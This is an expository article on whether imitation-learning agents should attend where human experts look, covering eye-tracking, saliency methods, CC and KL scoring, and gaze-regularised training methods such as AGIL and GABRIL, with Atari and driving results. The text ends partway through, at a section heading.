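# Human gaze and machine attention: whether agents should look where experts look, and what a match says about their goals

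## What is compared: eye movements, saliency maps and goals

Eye tracking measures where people look. Researchers have recorded the gaze of skilled people as they play video games, drive, steer robots or read images. Over the past decade, some have compared these records with maps of what a trained neural network responds to in the same image. Others use the records to train the network to respond to what experts look at. Both practices raise the questions of whether an artificial agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, should attend to what an expert attends to, and what follows about its goal if it does.

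*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines a frame from Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine, fights off enemies and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. In this frame, an enemy approaches from the left. Human attention falls on the enemy, according to a model the researchers trained on players' recorded gaze. The attention of one of their agents, a network that learned the game by trial and error, falls on the oxygen bar at the bottom of the screen. The agent may have overlooked a threat, or it may give distant dangers more weight than people do. The two attention maps might also have had little reason to agree on this frame, because they come from quite different measurements. Choosing among these explanations requires knowing how each map was produced, how researchers score the match,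 and what "goal" refers to.

### Where the eye goes

Human vision is sharp only at the fovea, a small pit in the retina that covers about the central two degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. To see a whole scene in detail, people have to move their eyes, which they do about three times a second. These fast jumps, called saccades, usually last 20 to 50 milliseconds, and the brain largely suppresses vision during them. Between saccades, the eyes pause in fixations, which last 200 to 300 milliseconds on average and supply nearly all the useful detail. These figures come from *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, but they apply well beyond advertising.

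Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018), in *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?*, surveyed 124 eye-movement researchers and found that their definitions of these terms varied widely, which neither background nor experience explained. Some researchers define a fixation as a period when the eye stays still, and others define it by its function, which is to keep an object on the fovea. The two definitions pick out the same moments when someone sits still in front of a picture, but not when someone watches an object while walking past it, because the eye then turns in the head the whole time. A "fixation" recorded from a driver in tracking glasses may therefore not be the same thing as one recorded from a gamer at a desk.

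People can also attend to something without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention. According to *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search*, Hermann von Helmholtz was probably the first to study it systematically. In a darkened room, he kept his eyes on a pinhole of light and found that he could still attend to a region away from it. Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside the laboratory. In *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) quote the psychologist Keith Rayner's opinion that, most of the time, attention is either where the eyes are pointing or just ahead of them, at the spot where they will land next.

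Even if Rayner is right, gaze is better evidence of what mattered to a player than of what didn't. A fixation on the enemy is a good sign that the enemy mattered, but the oxygen level may still matter to a player who doesn't look at the oxygen bar. Guo and colleagues suggest that people hold such slowly changing facts in working memory and check them only occasionally, so they barely show up in gaze data.

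### From samples to a gaze map

An eye tracker records a stream of screen positions. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) is a public dataset of people playing 20 Atari games. It was recorded at 1,000 positions a second and contains about 328 million usable samples from 117 hours of play. The average error was a low 0.4 degrees, and this accuracy is necessary because Atari objects are small.

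Software then sorts the samples into saccades and fixations. A common method, used in its standard form in *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display* (Mairon and Ben-Shahar, 2025), classes a movement as a saccade if its speed exceeds 30 degrees per second and its acceleration exceeds 8,000 degrees per second squared, and counts everything else as part of a fixation. These thresholds are conventions, and Hooge and colleagues warn that changing the settings can alter both the number and length of fixations, and that many users of commercial software do not realise they have made a choice.

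To turn the fixations into a gaze map, researchers place a small bell-shaped blob (a Gaussian) on each one, add up the blobs and rescale the result to sum to 1. The blob is usually one degree of visual angle wide. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) say this width is used because it approximates the size of the fovea and allows for the tracker's error.

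Most such maps omit the order in which the player looked at things. In Atari-HEAD, the game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, because human reactions take about a quarter of a second and at full speed the recorded action would have been a response to a much earlier frame. One frame of the game Frostbite took a player a single fixation and 217 milliseconds, while another took several eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds. The gaze map of the harder frame shows where the player looked, but not which place came first or which one decided the action.

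An agent also reaches situations that no recorded player encountered, so those frames have no gaze data to plot. The usual remedy is to train a second network on recorded gaze to predict a gaze map for any frame. The "human" map in the Seaquest comparison is one of these predictions.

### Mapping what a network responds to

A network has no eye movements to record, so researchers estimate a saliency map, a heat map of how much each part of the input affects the network's output. They usually make this estimate in one of three ways.

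Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly, and they do this for all pixels in one pass. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, works on the grid of features inside a late layer of an image network. It takes the gradient of the chosen output with respect to each feature channel and averages it over the grid to get one weight per channel. It then adds up the weighted channels and keeps only the positive part, which gives a coarse map that is stretched over the image. Gradients can miss a feature that the network relies on so firmly that a slight change makes no difference, and Grad-CAM also drops whatever counts against the chosen output. Guo and colleagues left gradient maps out of their analysis because they often highlight regions that contain nothing relevant to the task.

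Perturbation methods alter the image and watch what happens. Guo and colleagues blurred a small region around a pixel, ran the network on the original and on the blurred frame, and took half the squared distance between the two results:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

Here I is the frame, Φ(I, i, j) is the frame blurred around position (i, j), and π is the numbers the network computes just before it turns them into action probabilities. The researchers repeated this calculation on a grid of every fifth pixel and rescaled the map to sum to 1. The method can miss a cue when two objects carry the same information, because blurring either one alone changes little.

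Attention weights are numbers inside some networks that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of computation, so researchers can read them out directly. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* for networks that caption photographs. Each network divides the photograph into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and gives every patch a weight for each word it produces. Averaging over the words yields one map per photograph. Some of the networks compute 32 sets of weights in parallel. For those, the researchers reported the set that best matched human fixations, choosing it on some photographs and scoring it on others. Attention weights can miss processing before and after the weighting, since a patch may already carry information from its neighbours and later layers may not use what they receive.

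The three methods measure different things, so they may disagree even on the same network and frame. An attention similarity score, which measures how closely a network's map matches a gaze map, misses whatever the chosen method leaves out.

### Two ways to score a match

Write P for the network's map and Q for the human gaze map, both summing to 1. The correlation coefficient (CC) measures whether the two rise and fall together:

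CC(P, Q) = cov(P, Q) / (σ(P) · σ(Q))

The top is the covariance and the bottom the product of the standard deviations. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) with the human map as reference measures how badly the network's map serves as a stand-in for the human one:

KL(P, Q) = Σᵢ Qᵢ · ln(Qᵢ / Pᵢ)

A score of zero means a perfect match, and there is no upper limit. Researchers add a tiny constant to the formula to avoid dividing by zero.

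A four-cell screen is enough to show how the two differ. The human looks at cell 1 most of the time. The two agents' maps contain the same four values, arranged differently.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | CC | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | |
| Agent A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Agent B | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.58 | 1.62 |

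The CC calculation first subtracts the mean, 0.25, from every cell. The human map becomes (0.45, −0.15, −0.15, −0.15) and agent A's becomes (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2). Multiplying these maps cell by cell and adding the products gives 0.12. Dividing that by √(0.27 × 0.16), where 0.27 and 0.16 are the two maps' sums of squares, gives a CC of 0.58. For agent B, the same steps give a sum of −0.12 and a CC of −0.58.

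For KL, agent A's four terms are 0.31, −0.15, 0.07 and 0.07, which add up to 0.30. Agent B's are 1.85, −0.15, −0.15 and 0.07, which add up to 1.62. Nearly all of B's penalty comes from cell 1, where the human looked and B hardly did. Both agents put 0.45 on cell 2, against the human's 0.10, but that surplus adds no penalty itself. It raises KL only indirectly, because the map sums to 1 and extra attention on one cell leaves less for the others.

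If B's value in cell 1 drops further, to 0.005, and the difference moves to cell 4, CC falls from −0.58 to −0.70, while KL almost doubles, to 3.16. Guo and colleagues wanted KL alongside CC because KL responds more strongly to this kind of neglect. A player may be attending covertly to things the gaze map leaves out, and an agent should not be penalized for attending to them too.

CC also has a weakness, because it ignores contrast. An agent with the nearly flat map (0.253, 0.249, 0.249, 0.249) gets a perfect CC of 1, since its slight peak is in the right place. Its KL is 0.44, worse than agent A's.

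KL can penalize omissions severely on real photographs. Bylinskii and colleagues took human gaze maps, set a quarter of the above-average pixels to zero and scored the damaged maps against the originals. CC fell only to 0.85, but KL rose to 2.55, which is worse than the 2.09 that a uniform map receives.

### What counts as a high score

A CC of 0.5 means little until one knows what a person would get. People do not look at the same places as one another, so a fair test needs a human ceiling, an estimate of how well one person's gaze predicts another's. It also needs baselines, cheap maps that know nothing about the image or the task. Bylinskii and colleagues scored several on 300 photographs, each of which 39 people had viewed for two seconds:

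| Map compared with human gaze | CC | KL |
|---|---|---|
| One person's fixations, against everyone else's | 0.53 | 6.19 |
| Centre-weighted map | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Gaze map from a different photograph | 0.20 | 6.12 |
| Uniform map | 0.00 | 2.09 |

A map with only a central blob gets most of the correlation coefficient (CC) score that one real viewer's map gets when predicting where other people look. Both the blob and a uniform blank map score much better than the viewer on Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL). One viewer makes only four to six fixations in two seconds, which leaves large parts of the map at zero, and KL heavily penalizes zeros where other people looked. A network that produces smooth maps can therefore score better than a human observer on KL without identifying anything in the image.

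The centre map does so well partly because photographers put their subjects in the middle. But when Mairon and Ben-Shahar showed 20 students photographs at varying distances to the left or right of the point where they had to look first, the earliest fixations were still drawn to the centre of the photograph, wherever it appeared on the display. In games, the simple predictors are different. On Seaquest, Zhang and colleagues found that a motion map had a CC of 0.17 with recorded gaze and a map of colour and contrast had a CC of about zero, compared with 0.55 for a network trained on gaze.

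A recent study by Christian and colleagues shows how baselines can change the interpretation of a result. They compared their captioning networks with 49 people, who looked at 200 photographs either to describe the scene or to say what somebody in it was paying attention to. Their ceiling was the average rank correlation between two people on the same task, which was only 0.25 to 0.27. On the description task, their best network reached 89% of that ceiling, but the centre map reached 94%. After the researchers statistically removed the centre's influence from both the networks and the ceiling, the same network reached 54%. It therefore carried some information about the particular photograph, but much less than the 89% suggests. Its maps were also almost flat, spread over about 195 of the 196 patches, whereas human fixations covered the equivalent of 18 to 26. Rank correlation, like CC, is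 insensitive to this flatness.

The standard way to estimate the ceiling is to leave one person out, build a gaze map from the others and check how well it predicts that person's fixations. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026) point out in *Raising the Ceiling* that the best gaze-prediction models now match or beat such ceilings on several benchmarks, a sign that the ceilings are too low. They let the width of the blur vary with how tightly the fixations cluster, and mixed in a centre map and a gaze-prediction model. This raised the estimated agreement between observers by a median of 5 to 15% per image on their main measure. CC and KL both use the human map as the target, so changing how that map is drawn also changes every network's score and may change which network ranks first. Readers can interpret a score of "eighty per cent of human" only if they know the blur, the number of observers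 and the method used to estimate the ceiling.

### Reward, score and goal

Even if an agent's map matches the expert's by a fair measure and against sensible baselines, the agent may not share the expert's goal. An agent's goal is also different from its reward and its score, two numbers that are often used in its place. The reward is what the training procedure feeds back after each action, and training adjusts the network to collect more of it. The score is the evaluator's measure of how well the agent did, which in Atari is the points on the screen. The goal is what the agent pursues through its choices across situations, including situations that training did not distinguish.

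In the game Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road from the bottom of the screen to the top. Two agents could learn to play it with different goals, one to reach the far side of the road and the other to reach the top of the screen. In the ordinary game, they would take the same actions, earn the same reward and score, and have the same cars to watch. Their behavior would differ only if the game were changed so that the chicken started at the top. The first agent would then cross the road, and the second would stay where it was.

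Many of the agents that learn from gaze never receive a reward at all. They learn by behaviour cloning, which means copying the actions an expert took in recorded situations. The training data are pairs of a frame s and the expert's action a, and training adjusts the network to make the expert's actions as probable as possible, by minimising

J = −Σₜ ln P(aₜ | sₜ)

In Atari, this means choosing one of 18 actions for every frame. Gaze supervision adds recorded or predicted gaze in one of two ways. Gaze can be an extra input, so that the network learns P(a | s, g), where g is gaze, or it can be an output that the network learns to predict along with the action.

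A cloned agent can do badly in situations that its recordings don't cover. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use, and a clone's own errors can cause it. Experts rarely blunder, so their recordings contain few frames of a submarine in serious trouble. After one small error, the clone reaches a frame unlike those it learned from, makes another error and drifts further. Zhang and colleagues say this partly explains the large gap that remained between their agents and the human players. Changes in the environment can also cause distribution shift, such as different lighting in a robot's workspace or furniture that someone has moved.

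How accurately an agent copies a player is a weak guide to how well it plays. When Zhang and colleagues gave their cloned agents gaze information, a 1% gain in predicting the player's action in Breakout came with a 1,138% gain in game score. In Space Invaders, a 9% gain in prediction came with a gain of less than half a per cent in score. Neither prediction accuracy nor game score measures how the agent would cope with a changed game, or whether a supervisor could tell when it was about to fail. A better score, better generalization, better oversight and a better-looking explanation are separate results, and each needs its own evidence.

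Some researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, favour training agents on gaze. They argue that recorded actions show only what the expert did, while gaze gives some evidence of why, so an agent that learns from both should learn more. Others, including Guo and colleagues, use gaze as a check. They hold that experts look at the parts of a scene that matter, and that an agent whose map leaves those parts out has a fault worth looking for. Sceptics reply that a network that reads every patch of an image at once has no fovea to aim, so it can behave well without matching human gaze, and a match is not evidence of its goal.

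## The case for training agents on expert gaze

Recorded actions are often ambiguous. *AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Seaquest in which two identical enemies threaten the submarine, one from the left and the other from above. The frame doesn't show which enemy the player will deal with first, so a network trained only on frames and keypresses cannot predict the move. The player's gaze rests on one of the enemies, which shows which one they will deal with first.

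People see only a small area sharply, so they have to pick out the parts of a scene that matter to their task, and experts do this well. A camera image is equally sharp everywhere, so it doesn't show which parts matter, and the important object may be a ball a few pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard gaze as a selection of features that the expert has already made. Without gaze data, an agent has to learn from the expert's actions alone which pixels the expert was responding to.

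Supporters add that the expert makes this selection anyway. *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents* (Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues, 2024), which recorded drivers in a virtual-reality simulator, calls gaze an "easily obtained, continuous signal". *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes it as freely available, since an eye tracker records it with no extra work from the expert. Researchers still need special hardware and careful experimental design, which is why *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues), by a team that includes all four GABRIL researchers, calls gaze costly.

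### Causal confusion

Training on expert gaze is most promising when the recordings contain a misleading cue. Causal confusion means learning to act on a cue that accompanied the expert's action without causing it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with two models trained to imitate a driver. Model A learns from images that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Model B learns from the same images with the dashboard masked out.

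Braking lasts for many frames, and the light is already on in nearly all of them, so model A can copy the recordings almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is on. This rule fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car brakes, and model A has not learned to brake for pedestrians. Model B's input doesn't include the light, so it has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives well.

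Researchers normally test a clone on expert recordings kept out of training, but this test misses the mistake because the light goes with braking in those recordings too. De Haan and colleagues showed this in the game Pong by printing the previous action on the screen. Clones trained with this label predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings better than clones trained without it, but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving study in which a network given a record of the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one without it, but covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

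In both cases, extra information made the agent worse, which de Haan and colleagues treat as the telltale symptom. The correlation between cue and action holds while the expert is in control but breaks when the clone takes over. A policy that depends only on the causes of the expert's actions would still work after this distribution shift. Finding those causes requires an intervention, such as switching the dashboard light on by hand and seeing whether the expert brakes.

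De Haan and colleagues built a method around such interventions. They trained one network to act on any subset of its input variables. To find the right subset, they either asked the expert what to do in selected situations or let the candidate policies run and compared their rewards. This means that either an expert has to come back and answer questions or an unproven agent has to act. Supporters of gaze supervision hope to skip this step. They argue that a driver who looks at the pedestrian and ignores the dashboard has already shown which of the two caused the braking.

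### Ways to build gaze into training

The simplest way to use gaze is to make it part of the input. In *Utilizing Eye Gaze to Enhance the Generalization of Imitation Networks* (2019), one network predicts a map of where a driver would look. A second network, which drives, receives the camera image stacked with a copy that has been multiplied by this map. A method called ViSaRL instead adds the gaze map to the image as an extra channel. Either agent needs a gaze map to run, so a gaze-prediction network has to supply one for every frame.

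AGIL, short for Attention Guided Imitation Learning, uses a network with two pathways. One processes the whole frame, and the other processes the frame multiplied by a predicted gaze map, which darkens the areas the player is not expected to look at. The network averages their outputs to predict an action. Zhang and colleagues kept the whole-frame pathway because a player may be acting on something they saw earlier and remember. In Seaquest, adding the gaze pathway raised the accuracy of predicting the player's action from 46% to 62%.

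AGIL also needs predicted gaze at run time, and the predictions contain errors. When Zhang and colleagues trained a gaze-prediction network on one player, its maps had an average correlation (CC) with the recorded gaze of 0.48 in tests on the same player and 0.39 in tests on a different player.

In *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) argued that treating a gaze map as another input image makes the network larger for little benefit, because most of the map is close to zero. They instead used gaze to adjust dropout, a standard training technique that randomly switches off units so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. In gaze-modulated dropout (GMD), a unit's chance of being switched off depends on the gaze map's value at its location in the image. In the best-performing setting, a unit at the peak of the gaze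 map always stays on, while a unit in a region nobody looks at stays on only 30% of the time. At run time, the network multiplies its features by these probabilities, so it still needs a predicted gaze map.

Chen and colleagues trained a network to steer on two tracks in a driving simulator. Gaze made little difference on those tracks but helped the network generalize to new ones. On three new tracks, gaze-modulated dropout (GMD) with predicted gaze cut the steering error by 23.5% compared with ordinary dropout. When the network drove by itself on new tracks, it completed 89% of its overtaking manoeuvres with GMD, against 68% with ordinary dropout, and travelled 58.5% further between infractions.

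Chen and colleagues also tried a plain blob in the centre of the image as a control, because drivers mostly look straight ahead. The blob's correlation with recorded gaze was between 0.68 and 0.80, depending on the track, but on new tracks it led to larger steering errors than gaze did. The gaze maps therefore contained useful information beyond their central peak.

Other methods use gaze only during training. *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) presents Gaze Regularized Imitation Learning (GRIL), which trains a single network to predict both the expert's actions and the expert's gaze, in the hope that features useful for predicting gaze will also help predict actions. In a task that involved flying a simulated quadrotor to a target vehicle, GRIL reached the target more often than a behavioral clone trained without gaze and took more efficient paths.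 It also reproduced habits of the human pilots, such as looking to the side of the image just before turning that way.

Biswas and colleagues make two altered copies of each image. They blur the parts the driver did not look at in the first copy, and the parts the driver did look at in the second. They train the network to represent the original much like the first copy and unlike the second. This is called the contrastive method in later comparisons.

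*Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Short and colleagues, 2020) introduced coverage-based gaze loss (CGL), which penalises a network for overlooking what the expert looked at. CGL collapses the activations of the network's last convolutional layer (a layer that scans for local patterns and keeps their positions) into a map that sums to 1. The penalty is the KL divergence of this map from the gaze map, with the gaze map as reference, so the network stays largely free to use regions where the expert did not look. Training minimises a weighted mix of CGL and the ordinary cloning loss.

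Saran and colleagues report that CGL raised scores by an average of 95% across 20 Atari games, using 15 minutes of recordings per game. More than half of that average comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where the score rose from 100 to 1,200, a gain of 1,100%. The mean gain across the other 19 games is 42%.

The same researchers tested a version of AGIL that kept its second pathway but fed it the ordinary frame, so the network had the extra capacity but no gaze data. With 300 minutes of recordings per game, this version scored 28% higher than plain cloning on average, while AGIL scored 52% higher than plain cloning. More than half of AGIL's advantage therefore appeared without any gaze data. In another control, they replaced the gaze map in CGL with a map of whatever was moving on the screen. For agents that had to infer the expert's actions from video, with 15 minutes of recordings, the motion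 map raised scores by 134% and the gaze map by 161%.

### Atari-HEAD and the early gains

Most of the early Atari results came from Atari-HEAD, a public dataset of gaze and gameplay. Its four players were amateurs who knew the games. The game paused at each frame until they acted, but they could hold down a key to run it at 20 frames a second, a third of its normal speed. Zhang and colleagues call this semi-frame-by-frame play.

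The slower pace was meant to improve the gaze data as well as the actions. In Freeway at full speed, a player was looking at a red car when a pink one hit the chicken a fifth of a second later, too soon for the player's eyes to move. A gaze map from that moment would teach an agent to ignore the pink car. With time to look around, the players matched or beat recognised world records in eight of the 20 games, although those records were set at normal speed.

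Zhang and colleagues then trained AGIL on the dataset and reported an average gain in game score of 115% over plain cloning. For several years, figures of this size were the main evidence for gaze supervision, but this average needs to be read as carefully as CGL's. A 1,138% gain in Breakout pulls the average up, but the score in that game rose only from 1.3 points to 16.1, while the human players averaged 440. The median gain across games was about 52%. AGIL improved the score in 19 of the 20 games, but by under half a per cent in three of them.

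In the early papers, agents that use gaze score higher than plain clones fairly consistently. This is weaker evidence that gaze reduces causal confusion, because a higher score in the ordinary game can have other causes, including a larger network. Saran and colleagues tested for causal confusion directly by printing the previous action on each frame, as de Haan and colleagues had done. Plain clones lost 48% of their score on average and agents with CGL lost 34%, so gaze helped but left most of the damage. The test also favored gaze, because the researchers added the labels to old recordings and the players could not have looked at labels they never saw.

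### How GABRIL works

GABRIL (Gaze-Based Regularization in Imitation Learning) mainly targets causal confusion. It trains a network to have strong activations where the expert looks and weak ones elsewhere, and it needs no gaze data at run time.

The first step is to build a gaze map for each frame, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a mask. A single frame lasts only a fraction of a second and usually contains one gaze position, too little to show everything the expert is keeping track of. The researchers therefore add the gaze positions from the k frames before and the k frames after:

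ḡᵢ = Σⱼ α^|j| · N(pᵢ₊ⱼ, γ² · β^(−2|j|)), for j from −k to k

Here pᵢ₊ⱼ is the gaze position j frames away from frame i, and N is a Gaussian blob centred on it. α makes distant frames count for less. In Atari it is 0.7, so a position three frames away has about a third of the weight of the present one. γ sets the width of the blob, and β, at 0.99, makes it slightly wider with each frame of distance, because the object may have moved. The researchers then rescale the mask to run from 0 to 1.

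Past gaze positions stand in for the expert's visual memory. Future positions are useful because experts tend to look at objects that are about to matter, and they are available because training uses finished recordings. Summing the positions also gives more weight to fixations, which last several frames, than to points recorded in the middle of a saccade.

The second step compares the mask with the network's activations. An encoder ψ turns the image o into a grid of features with many channels. The function φ takes the absolute value of each feature, averages over the channels, applies a softmax (which makes the values positive and sum to 1) and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The loss is

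L = L_BC + λ · (1/NM) · Σᵢ ‖φ(ψ(oᵢ)) − gᵢ‖²

L_BC is the ordinary cloning loss, N is the number of frames, M is the number of pixels in a mask, and λ is the weight given to gaze. Squaring the difference penalizes both activation where the expert did not look and a lack of activation where the expert did. GABRIL is stricter than CGL in this respect. It can directly suppress activation on a dashboard light, but also on something the expert was attending to covertly.

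### A proof with two weak premises

Banayeeanzade and colleagues motivate the loss with a short proof. They divide what goes into an image into causal factors s, such as the state of a traffic light, and confounders t, such as the light on the dashboard. A policy π is robust if changing the confounders does not change its actions:

P(π(o) | do(s, t)) = P(π(o) | do(s, t′))

"Do" marks an intervention, in which someone sets the factors by hand. The proof assumes that the confounders do not affect the expert's gaze g. It also assumes that the network's features determine the gaze map through φ, and that φ has an inverse, which would recover all the features from the gaze map.

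The policy computes its action from the features ψ(o), so π(o) = f(ψ(o)) for some function f. If the gaze is g = φ(ψ(o)) and φ has an inverse, then ψ(o) = φ⁻¹(g), and the action is f(φ⁻¹(g)). The image then affects the action only through gaze. Changing the dashboard light does not change the gaze, so it cannot change the action.

Neither assumption holds in practice, as the researchers concede. Confounders can distract even an expert, and a driver may well glance at a dashboard light that comes on. The inverse is a more serious problem, because a competent agent has to work without it. Suppose the driver looks at a traffic light in the same way whether it is red or green. The two gaze maps are then identical, so an agent whose features contain nothing else would be perfectly robust to the dashboard light but unable to tell when to stop. Banayeeanzade and colleagues point out that a policy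 that always takes the same action is also robust under their definition.

The features are therefore meant to hold more than gaze, and the φ used cannot be inverted because averaging over channels discards information. The extra information in the features may then include the dashboard light, which the proof no longer rules out. The proof is a reason someone might try this loss, but experiments are needed to show whether it works.

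### Results in Atari

For those experiments, Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games, at 10 to 20 frames a second. They made a new dataset because plain cloning had done poorly on Atari-HEAD in preliminary tests. They suggest this may be because the experts had played suboptimally, but they do not pursue that explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the near-record scores in Atari-HEAD.

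They tested each method on the normal games and on "confounded" versions with the previous action printed on the screen. For each method and game, they trained eight agents and scored each with 100 random seeds. They measured the percentage gain over plain cloning in the same version of the game. One of the rivals, OREO, uses no gaze. It divides the image into object-like parts and hides whole parts at random during training, so the network cannot depend on any single object.

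| Method | Gaze map at run time? | Mean gain, normal | Median gain, normal | Mean gain, confounded | Median gain, confounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | Yes | −11.8% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −0.3% |
| AGIL | Yes | 3.5% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| Contrastive | No | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% | −0.3% |
| CGL | No | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.8% | −1.3% |
| GRIL | No | 5.2% | 1.8% | 12.8% | 8.6% |
| GMD | Yes | 9.6% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 15.8% |
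| OREO (no gaze) | No | 13.0% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% |
| GABRIL | No | 13.0% | 8.8% | 27.1% | 21.5% |
| OREO + GABRIL | No | 21.9% | 16.1% | 29.3% | 25.4% |
| GMD + GABRIL | Yes | 22.7% | 21.2% | 32.7% | 27.0% |

In the normal games, GABRIL and OREO have the same mean gain, 13.0%, and OREO has the slightly higher median, so someone who only wanted better scores in these games could use OREO and not collect gaze data. But combining the two methods raises the gain to 21.9%, so gaze seems to contribute something that hiding objects at random does not.

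The methods separate in the confounded games, which include the misleading label. GABRIL's mean gain there is 27.1%, against 17.9% for GMD and 11.3% for OREO, and GABRIL beats plain cloning in 14 of the 15 games. We would expect this pattern if gaze reduces causal confusion, and it is the study's best evidence for training agents on expert gaze.

These percentages compare each method with a clone already impaired by the label, so they do not show how much impairment remains. Averaged over the 15 games, the label reduced scores from their normal level by about 30% for plain clones, 31% for OREO and 22% for GABRIL. GABRIL therefore made its agents less dependent on the label, but not robust in the sense of the proof. In Demon Attack, a shooting game, its score still fell from 1,123 to 437. The researchers also seem to have added the label to the training images after the games were played.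 If so, the players never saw it, which guaranteed that the assumption that gaze ignores confounders would hold. A harder test would use a cue that experts do look at.

The older methods did far worse here than on Atari-HEAD. CGL's mean gain fell from 95% to 1.4%, and AGIL's from 115% to 3.5%. The studies differ in their games, players, recordings and tuning, so the new figures do not refute the old ones. But when a method's benefit can shrink this much from one dataset to another, its effect size is not yet dependable, and so far GABRIL's Atari result comes from a single dataset that its own designers recorded.

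The abstract of the GABRIL paper gives a much larger figure, putting the improvement over behaviour cloning in Atari at around "179% more" than that of other baselines. Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not show how they calculated this, but it may come from the gains in their table. Across the two versions of the games, GMD combined with GABRIL gained 22.7 + 32.7 = 55.4, while the best rivals gained 13.0 (OREO, normal) + 17.9 (GMD, confounded) = 30.9. Dividing 55.4 by 30.9 gives 1.79. If so, the combined method gained 179% as much as the best rivals, which is 79% more, and GABRIL alone gained about 30% more.

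### Results in simulated driving

The second test used CARLA, an urban driving simulator. Banayeeanzade and colleagues chose ten driving tasks that seemed especially likely to produce causal confusion and recorded 20 expert drives for each, 71 minutes in all. CARLA's driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other faults.

On routes from the training data, GABRIL scored 57.9 and plain cloning 49.7, a gain of 8.2 points. The contrastive method had the next largest gain, 4.7 points. The ratio of the two gains is 1.76, so the abstract's figure of 76% more improvement is correct. This also supports reading "179%" as a ratio. On unseen routes, with new combinations of weather and lighting, GABRIL scored 25.6 and plain cloning 17.0, a gain of 8.5 points. AGIL reached 25.4 and GRIL 25.3, so GABRIL's lead over them was negligible. The researchers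 trained only one model per method, and a second training run might well have changed the order.

Gong and colleagues later reused the same recordings in a new evaluation. GABRIL's gains over plain cloning held up well, at 7.4 points on seen routes and 7.7 on unseen ones, but it fell behind AGIL on the unseen routes, scoring 19.9 to AGIL's 28.7. When the researchers drew icons of the previous steering and braking on each image, the three methods ranked in the same order on unseen routes, with AGIL at 21.9, GABRIL at 19.7 and plain cloning at 8.8.

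The researchers' own method, AutoFocus-IL, scored highest in every condition without using gaze. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, picks out the objects that matter for the task. The researchers turn the objects' positions into a map and use it as they would a gaze mask. On the unseen routes without icons, this method scored 30.2. The result supports the idea that guiding a network's attention helps it drive, but weakens the claim that the guidance has to come from human gaze.

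Collecting less gaze data would also reduce the cost. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GABRIL still performed reasonably well in two Atari games, Seaquest and Demon Attack, when they used all the recorded actions but only a fifth of the gaze data. Robots are a harder case because gaze data is noisier when an expert moves around an open workspace than when they sit at a screen.

### Confusion over time

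GABRIL does not address causal confusion that arises over time, as its designers acknowledge. An agent that sees several recent frames can often infer what the expert has just done. Experts tend to do the same thing from one moment to the next, so the agent can match the recordings very well by repeating the last action. Researchers call this the copycat problem. In a related failure, driving networks that receive the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped.

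A gaze mask selects regions of an image, so it can't remove a shortcut that relies on information in the regions the expert watches. In the confounded Atari games, the previous action appeared as a label at one spot on the screen, where a mask could suppress it. When the same information lies in the difference between two frames, it is spread over the objects the expert is watching. An agent could attend to the right traffic light and still have learned to stay stopped because it was stopped a moment ago.

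Other remedies have not solved causal confusion. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) surveys its known forms, including robot controllers that base their movements on the camera angle and ignore the written instruction. Each form has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. The general remedy is still to ask the expert what to do in the situations the agent gets into, which training on gaze was supposed to avoid.

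## The case for using likeness to human attention as a check on agents

Gaze can also help an overseer check an agent after training. The overseer can let the agent learn without gaze data, then compare its saliency map with a map of where an expert would look. If good agents come to attend to what experts attend to, the frames where the two maps disagree are sensible places to look for faults. The comparison takes little work, because a gaze-prediction network can supply the human map for thousands of frames that no expert has seen. Gaze supervision makes this check less informative, because if an agent was trained to match gaze, a good match shows mainly that the training worked.

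The argument assumes that reward draws the attention of people and agents to the same things. *Gazing at Rewards* (2025) provides some evidence that reward guides where people look. Participants collected items of different value from images, and they looked at regions with higher average rewards and looked longer at the more valuable items. The main evidence about agents comes from the Atari study by Guo and colleagues.

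### The design of the Atari study

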